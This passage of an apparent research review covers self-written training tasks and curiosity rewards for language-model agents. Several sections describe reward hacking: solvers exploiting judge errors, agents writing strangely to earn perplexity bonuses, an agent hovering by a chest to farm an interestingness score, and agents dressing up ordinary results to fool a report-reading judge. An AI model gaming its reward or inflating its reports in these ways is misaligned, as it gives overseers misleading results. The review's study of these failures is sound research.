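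R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but its proposer can ask for the same calculation in different words. Li and colleagues grouped the proposer's questions by the mathematics they required. The five largest groups made up 17 per cent of the sampled training questions in the first round and 69 per cent in the fifth. R-Zero's wording check split the largest group into 22 clusters, which weakened the penalty for repeating the same mathematics.

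In their own system, R-Quest, Li and colleagues compare each new question with K others from the same batch and reject it if any of them is essentially the same task. A question whose type makes up a share r of the batch passes with a probability of about (1 − r)ᴷ. With K = 8, that is 43 per cent for a type that makes up 10 per cent of the batch and 6 per cent for one that makes up 30 per cent. Raising K to 16 made the questions more varied but the solver worse, possibly because it also removed harder versions of familiar problems.

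A strict gate does not sustain the supply of new tasks either. Late in Pu and colleagues' training with a strict gate, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. The solver kept improving for a while by practising old tasks, then stopped improving. Letting in invalid tasks did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

Human-written examples can make the questions a model writes more varied. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had models write 1,000 questions under different conditions and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced about 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. Drawing on a whole pool of human-written instructions raised the figure to about 29, more than the 20 in the pool.

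### When no program can check the task

Li and colleagues trained the solver to screen ordinary mathematics questions. Before the loop began, they used labels from GPT-5.6-Sol to teach it to answer "INVALID" to flawed questions, and penalized it for rejecting good ones. In the loop, the solver examines each question nine times, and the system rejects the question if most of the replies are "INVALID".

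By the tenth round, the solver's validity check caught 86 per cent of the invalid questions in a set held out from training, but it also rejected about 40 per cent of the valid ones. R-Quest's average on mathematics tests still rose from 46.2 per cent to 51.9 per cent after ten rounds, while R-Zero's peaked at 49.1 per cent in the third round and fell to 34.6 per cent by the tenth. Without the validity check, R-Quest also collapsed late in training, but without the novelty check it declined only mildly.

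In the tenth round, R-Quest's majority answers to valid questions were right only 55 per cent of the time. The solver kept improving anyway, which fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that scattered errors tend to cancel out. But the gate depended on a stronger model to begin with, and the same model judged whether the questions were valid. A developer training the strongest available model would have no stronger model to use.

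Yu and colleagues' survey found that most work on self-written tasks stays in areas where a program can check the result. In other areas, such as creative writing, developers often use another language model as the judge. Yu and colleagues tested nine such judges on 150 comparisons in which an answer's length, formatting or tone could mislead them. The judges averaged between 36 and 54 per cent correct without written criteria, and between 64 and 84 per cent with them. A solver or proposer trained against a judge can still learn to exploit its remaining errors. Yang and colleagues warn that solvers, proposers and judges may adapt to one another while performance stalls or declines by any independent measure.

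## Curiosity and open-ended goals in language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

Rewarding learning instead of error removes much of the attraction of noise, but the usual method requires retraining the world model after every observation. A language model can also learn from its context, the text it has received so far. If the context contains a few examples of a pattern, the model's predictions adjust to the pattern while its weights stay the same. With this in-context learning, it may be possible to measure progress with little computation by comparing a frozen model's predictions with and without a particular observation in its context.

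In June 2026 Elmoznino and colleagues worked out when this comparison measures information gain. They assume a sequence model already trained on many different worlds that predicts as well as the history allows. The model stays frozen while a separate policy learns to explore. The reward can use only the probabilities the model gives to observations, though the researchers may hide parts of the history from the model.

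### What a frozen model can measure

Surprise needs only one of these probabilities, but it includes noise. Learning progress is harder to compute. Suppose an agent opens a door and finds a hallway. Its progress is how much better the model would now predict the result of opening that door again from the same place. But once the hallway is in the context, the frozen model predicts what comes after the hallway, and it has no general way to apply what it learned to the earlier step.

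Elmoznino and colleagues therefore proposed a reward that looks forward. For an observation s, it adds up the following difference over all later observations in the episode:

log₂ p(later observation | full history) − log₂ p(later observation | history with s hidden)

An observation earns reward if seeing it makes the rest of the episode easier to predict. With h for the history before s, s′ for the next observation and θ for the unknown facts about the world, the expected reward is

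information gain + I(s;s′|h,θ) − I(s;θ|h, later observations)

The subtracted term is whatever s reveals about the world that no other observation in the episode reveals. It shrinks to zero in long episodes if later observations eventually reveal everything. The added term, which does not shrink, measures how much s helps to predict the next observation even for an agent that already knows exactly how its world works, because the next state depends on the present one.

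The added term can bring back the noisy-TV problem. If the television in the four-room world showed each random picture for two steps, seeing a new picture would let the agent predict the next step. The agent would earn 4 bits every second step, or 200 bits in a hundred steps, without learning anything. It would earn nothing in the puzzle room, because each fact appears only once and does not help predict anything later.

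Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward computed from a finite number of the model's probabilities has an expected value equal to the information gain in every world. A finite set of probabilities depends only on certain averages over the possible worlds. Two collections of worlds can share all those averages, and so produce the same reward, while offering different amounts of information. A reward that only approximates the information gain may still be useful.

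One way to reduce the unwanted term is to skip the observations just after s and score only those much later, when the state of the world no longer depends on its earlier state. This becomes exact only as both the gap and the number of later observations grow without limit. Sequence models are also poorly suited to predicting across long unseen stretches.

### When each experiment starts afresh

The difficulty disappears if the outcome of an action depends on the action and θ but not on the current state, as when tossing a coin or testing a fresh sample in a laboratory. One observation then helps predict the next only by revealing something about θ, so the added term is zero.

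Researchers can also compute learning progress. They can prompt the frozen model to predict what would happen if the agent repeated its last action, and read off the probability of the same outcome.

The first toss of the doubtful coin, which is either fair or two-headed, has an expected information gain of 0.31 bits and a slightly higher expected learning progress of 0.36 bits. The forward-looking reward averages 0.07 bits if one more toss follows, 0.20 bits if three follow and 0.31 bits if ten follow. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that, in settings like this, the expected forward-looking reward never exceeds the information gain and the expected learning progress is never below it.

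They tested both rewards on three tasks:

| Task | Steps per episode | What the agent has to discover | Source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a function | 26 | The function's values across a square | Half the tiles of an 8 by 8 checkerboard |
| Mastermind | 8 | One of 279,936 codes | A colour that the program replaces at random |
| Alchemy | 5 | How 6 potions change 108 types of stone | A type of stone that turns into a random one |

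On the function task, the noise on the bad tiles had five times the variance of the function. The policy trained on surprise sought out those tiles and did worse than random choice. Its estimates got worse during training even as its reward rose. Policies trained on either measure of learning did as well as a policy trained directly on the test score. In Alchemy without noise, the policies trained on surprise and on the forward-looking reward did best. With noise, the policy trained on the forward-looking reward still did best, but the one trained on surprise again did worse than random choice.

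These results show that a frozen model can support curiosity, but all three tasks have the structure under which the theory predicts success. A coding agent's tasks lack that structure, because each command changes the files that the next command acts on. The frozen models were 12-layer networks trained for each task on random actions, not general language models. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large language models often give poorly calibrated probabilities, and that a model trained on random behaviour may predict badly once a policy starts choosing unusual experiments.

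### Five requirements for curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents explore by varying their sampling and are not curious. Raising the temperature, generating many answers or searching a tree of ideas changes how software draws text from the model. Adding memories or search results changes the model's input, but none of these methods changes how the model turns a given context into predictions.

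They set out five requirements for a curious agent:

- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly for how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context.
- In open-ended settings, it also chooses what to investigate.

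For example, an agent studying a new material might generate many hypotheses and test them in any order, adding each failure to its context. A curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, run the experiment that best distinguishes between the hypotheses, and use the result to choose the next experiment. To check for the third requirement, Amayuelas and colleagues suggest offering an agent two actions of similar value for its task. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and lose that preference when the researchers remove the intrinsic reward.

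An agent can meet the requirements and still settle on trivial solutions. The third requirement allows prediction error to be used as a measure of expected improvement, so an agent could learn the probabilities of a television's static, remember them and keep watching. An agent free to choose what to investigate could also memorise an endless list of random telephone numbers, each of which it can predict perfectly after seeing it once.

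### Unusual wording

The requirement to predict the environment excludes several methods that their developers call curious. Amayuelas and colleagues discuss Curiosity-Driven Exploration, which gives a language model a bonus for responses with high perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprise per token, so the bonus depends on the model's own words:

surprise at its own words = −log₂ p(answer | question)

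surprise about the world = −log₂ p(observation | history, action)

Suppose an agent earns a bonus for the perplexity of its text. If it reports a leaking pump at 1 bit of surprise per token, then rephrases the report as a riddle at 4 bits per token, the perplexity rises from 2 to 16, although the agent has learned nothing more about the pump. A predictable command such as "run the test" earns almost no bonus, even if the result overturns the agent's beliefs.

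The trivial solution is to write strangely unless another reward limits this, as with the curiosity bonus in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that varied output can help by widening the search for a solution, but the variety does not show that the agent has learned how its environment works.

### Do fixed weights rule out curiosity?

An obvious objection to their argument is in-context learning, since the observations that accumulate in a model's context can improve its predictions about the environment. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this can meet their first two requirements. They reply that an ordinary agent still chooses actions to complete its task rather than to learn, and that it loses the improvement when the observations drop out of its context.

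The policies trained by Elmoznino and colleagues weaken part of this reply. Their weights are also fixed after training, yet they choose informative experiments in worlds they have not seen before. Fixed weights therefore do not prevent an agent from acting to learn if its training rewarded this. Amayuelas and colleagues count this research as a step towards their third requirement. The demand for lasting memory is easier to dispute, since a person who forgets everything overnight can still be curious during the day.

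Another objection is that agents with tools already investigate, since they run commands, read the results and adjust what they do next. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that interaction is necessary for investigation but not sufficient, and cite evidence that agents often fail to use what they find.

### Solutions left unopened

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three sets of tasks: command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench), problems in real software (SWE-Bench Verified), and everyday chores such as sending messages (AppWorld). In the first two, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, they added a command described in its help text as returning the complete solution to the task.

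| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the file or command | Runs in which it tried to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover three models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. An agent might have a good reason to leave such a file alone, such as suspecting a trap or thinking that using the answer would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the agents' reasoning after each sighting. It found no suspicion, and it found a stated preference for solving the task independently in at most 5 per cent of cases. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b did not mention the command in 78 per cent of these cases and mentioned it without following up in 21 per cent. This check would miss any reasons the agents did not write down.

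The agents could use the solutions when something drew their attention to them. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened or ran the file in 37 per cent of runs. Asking the model, when it discovered the file, whether anything it had seen might be relevant raised this to 53 per cent, and telling it to run the file raised it to 95 per cent. The information was in the context and the weights did not change, so the main obstacle was the choice of action. This supports the third of the five requirements more than it supports the complaint about fixed weights. The experiment did not measure whether the agents' predictions improved.

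The same model used the planted file more often when it reasoned more. At the lowest reasoning setting, it did so in only 11 per cent of Terminal-Bench runs. On SWE-Bench Verified, adding a file editor raised the success rate from 46.9 to 50.9 per cent but lowered the use of planted solutions from 17.4 to 11.3 per cent. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with a dedicated editor starts editing before it has looked around.

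Rewarding agents during training for opening planted solutions would work poorly, because they could learn to open anything labelled "solution". The most effective general prompt told agents to investigate every file they discovered. It also raised success on the original Terminal-Bench tasks from 40 to 44.5 per cent, but in a large codebase an agent following it could spend all its time reading. Three attempts to train agents to make better use of unexpected information did not increase their use of the planted solutions.

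### Theories about a small world

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) uses an intrinsic reward to make a language-model system look for information. A language model predicts the result of each action in a text game, using a list of hypotheses about the game in its prompt. A second copy of the model proposes changes to the hypotheses, and the system usually keeps changes that make recent events more predictable. A small neural network explores the game to earn the intrinsic reward.

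In the game, water turns seeds into plants, and a small animal needs one plant to grow up while a large one needs two. Levy and colleagues compared several ways of exploring. In their scores, 0 means the hypotheses did not improve predictions over training as a whole, and 1 means predictions were perfect throughout.

| Reward for exploring | Growing plants | Growing small animals | Growing large animals |
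|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress on single events | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Learning progress by type of event | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| None (random actions) | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Prediction error worked best as a reward, the opposite of what one would expect from the noisy-TV problem. Levy and colleagues attribute this partly to the game's wording. Complicated events involve more objects and so have longer descriptions, which are harder to predict, so the reward happened to lead the agent towards them. They do not expect the same ranking in more complex environments. Learning progress measured on single events was noisy, and the agent rewarded for it mostly walked up to objects. Grouping events by type made the signal steadier, as regions had done for Oudeyer's robots, but the researchers supplied the groups.

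Levy and colleagues measure learning progress by the absolute size of the change in log-probability, so the agent earns as much reward when a prediction gets worse as when it gets better. The system also tests new hypotheses only on recent events, so it can forget what it learned earlier. An agent could in principle earn reward indefinitely by making the hypotheses switch back and forth, though Levy and colleagues do not report this behaviour.

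The scores also overstate how much the system understood. When the model used the hypotheses found by following prediction error, its three most likely predictions included the correct result 74 per cent of the time for plants and 29 per cent for large animals, but only 2 per cent for small animals. Levy and colleagues found that, for plants, the hypotheses raised the probability of every possible result, right or wrong, so part of the gain probably came from learning how the game phrases its messages. When they changed the phrasing, the system could no longer predict any of the growth events.

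### Changing the model's mind

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, rewarded a change of belief directly. Their system receives a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs a program to test it, and reads the result. The system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after it sees the result, and turns the answers into probability distributions. If k₁ of n answers are "true" before the test and k₂ of n after it, the distributions are

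before = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

Beta(a, b) is a standard distribution over probabilities, with an average of a/(a + b). Suppose the model outputs "true" in two of ten answers before the test and nine of ten after it. The average moves from 3/12 (25 per cent) to 12/22 (about 55 per cent), and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is about 3.5 bits. Because the average has crossed 50 per cent, the system counts this as a discovery and explores further in that direction.

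Over 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, the system's tree search made 5 to 29 per cent more discoveries of this kind than other ways of searching with the same reward. Agarwal and colleagues then asked people with graduate training in science to judge findings from four datasets. They compared belief change with rewards based on the model's own verdicts:

| Reward | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
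|---|---|---|---|
| Change of belief | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| Model says it is surprised | 11% | 76% | 80% |
| Model says the idea is interesting | 15% | 74% | 78% |
| Model says the idea is useful | 21% | 73% | 78% |

Measuring a change of belief worked far better than asking the model whether it was surprised. But the judges rated the resulting findings as no more interesting or useful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to serve as rewards. The result also means that surprising findings are not necessarily worth having.

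Rewarding belief change also has trivial solutions. The system measures the model's prior belief from the hypothesis without including the results of earlier experiments. The same discovery can therefore shift a frozen model's belief again if the hypothesis is reworded, much as a forgetful agent can relearn the same eight facts. Agarwal and colleagues merge duplicates after the search ends, which removes them from the final list, but the duplicates still count toward the reward that guides the search.

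Chance can also produce false discoveries. Among 500 tests of effects that do not exist, about 25 would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. Each could shift a model from correctly predicting no effect to predicting one. Human checkers found that about 98 per cent of a sample of experiments were valid and correctly programmed, but such experiments can still produce false positives. Testing the surprising findings on fresh data would expose many of them.

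### Borrowing a sense of what is interesting

Other researchers use language models to estimate what people would find interesting. Because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people do, it can rate a drawer as more promising than a patch of wall before a robot has touched either. *OMNI*, a 2023 method described in *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to pick training tasks that are both learnable and interesting.

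In their own method, Sancaktar and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of images from an agent's early exploration and asked which was more interesting. They trained a small network to reproduce these preferences and used its score as a reward. The agent also received a reward for disagreement between several world models:

reward = interestingness + β × disagreement

The weight β is larger when the agent is already somewhere interesting, so the agent first goes to a promising place and then tries new things there.

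Rewarding an agent only for interestingness produced a clear trivial solution in a game where it had to find a key and use it to open a chest. The agent often carried the key to the chest and hovered there. This scene scored highly under GPT-4's preferences, and opening the chest would have ended the episode and the reward. An agent that hoards options avoids irreversible actions in much the same way.

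Adding a reward for disagreement between the world models got the agent to open the chest more often. But disagreement fades once the models have learned what opening the chest does, while the score for standing beside it stays the same. In a longer run, standing there could become the best choice again. Making that score fall with repetition would remove this incentive.

The combined reward helped with exploration. On a simulated desk, the robot arm handled most objects more often than arms rewarded for disagreement alone or by random network distillation. The disagreement-only arm mostly stretched itself out. In the key games, agents that started from the world models built during this exploration also learned the actual task faster.

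An agent can satisfy such a judge without doing anything interesting. The reward in *SENSEI* depends on how a scene looks, so a convincing picture of an open drawer might score as well as an actual open drawer. This is easier for a language-model agent whose judge reads reports, because the agent can make an ordinary result sound important. Ideas that the model called interesting received low surprise ratings, which shows that its judgment can be a poor guide to what people will learn. Checking results in the environment would catch false reports, but not true ones that are dull and well written.

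### Novel but still learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, tried to define what an endlessly inventive system should produce. They imagine an observer watching a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, game strategies or scientific results. Let L(t,T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

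novel: for every t and every T > t, some later T′ has L(t,T′) > L(t,T)

learnable: L(t′,T) < L(t,T) whenever t < t′ < T

The sequence always has an artifact further ahead that is harder to predict, but seeing more of the sequence always makes any given future artifact easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues test the definition on two televisions. The first shows noise with fixed odds. Once an observer has learned the odds, nothing new appears, so it does not stay novel. The second occasionally switches to an arbitrary new kind of noise. It stays novel, but it is not learnable because earlier kinds of noise do not help the observer predict the next one.

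Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A sequence of aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to an alien expert. It also depends on time and memory. A person reading ever harder encyclopedia articles eventually forgets the early ones, so they stop making the later ones easier. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for people because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. In AdA, an agent trained on billions of variations of simulated tasks, novelty levelled off after about a month.

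Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that the novelty condition is unnecessary, since learning that does not stagnate already requires new information. This holds only if the learning does not fade, and it does fade for an observer who keeps refining an estimate of a television's odds.

The two conditions together still allow a trivial solution. Imagine a machine that tosses a fair coin each day and prints the complete list of results so far. After t days, an observer knows t of the T results on a future list, so its expected surprise at that list is

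L(t,T) = T − t bits

The difference T − t grows with T, so the lists are novel, and shrinks as t increases, so they are learnable. The machine is therefore open-ended under the definition. Dividing by the length of the list does not change this result, because (T − t)/T also rises with T and falls as t increases.

Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what is interesting by choosing an error measure, which has to be fixed before the observer knows anything about the system. An observer who does not care about coin tosses can choose a measure that ignores them, and a machine that only produces coin tosses then fails the test. But a designer who wants to train a system this way has to write down the measure in advance, including what it should ignore.
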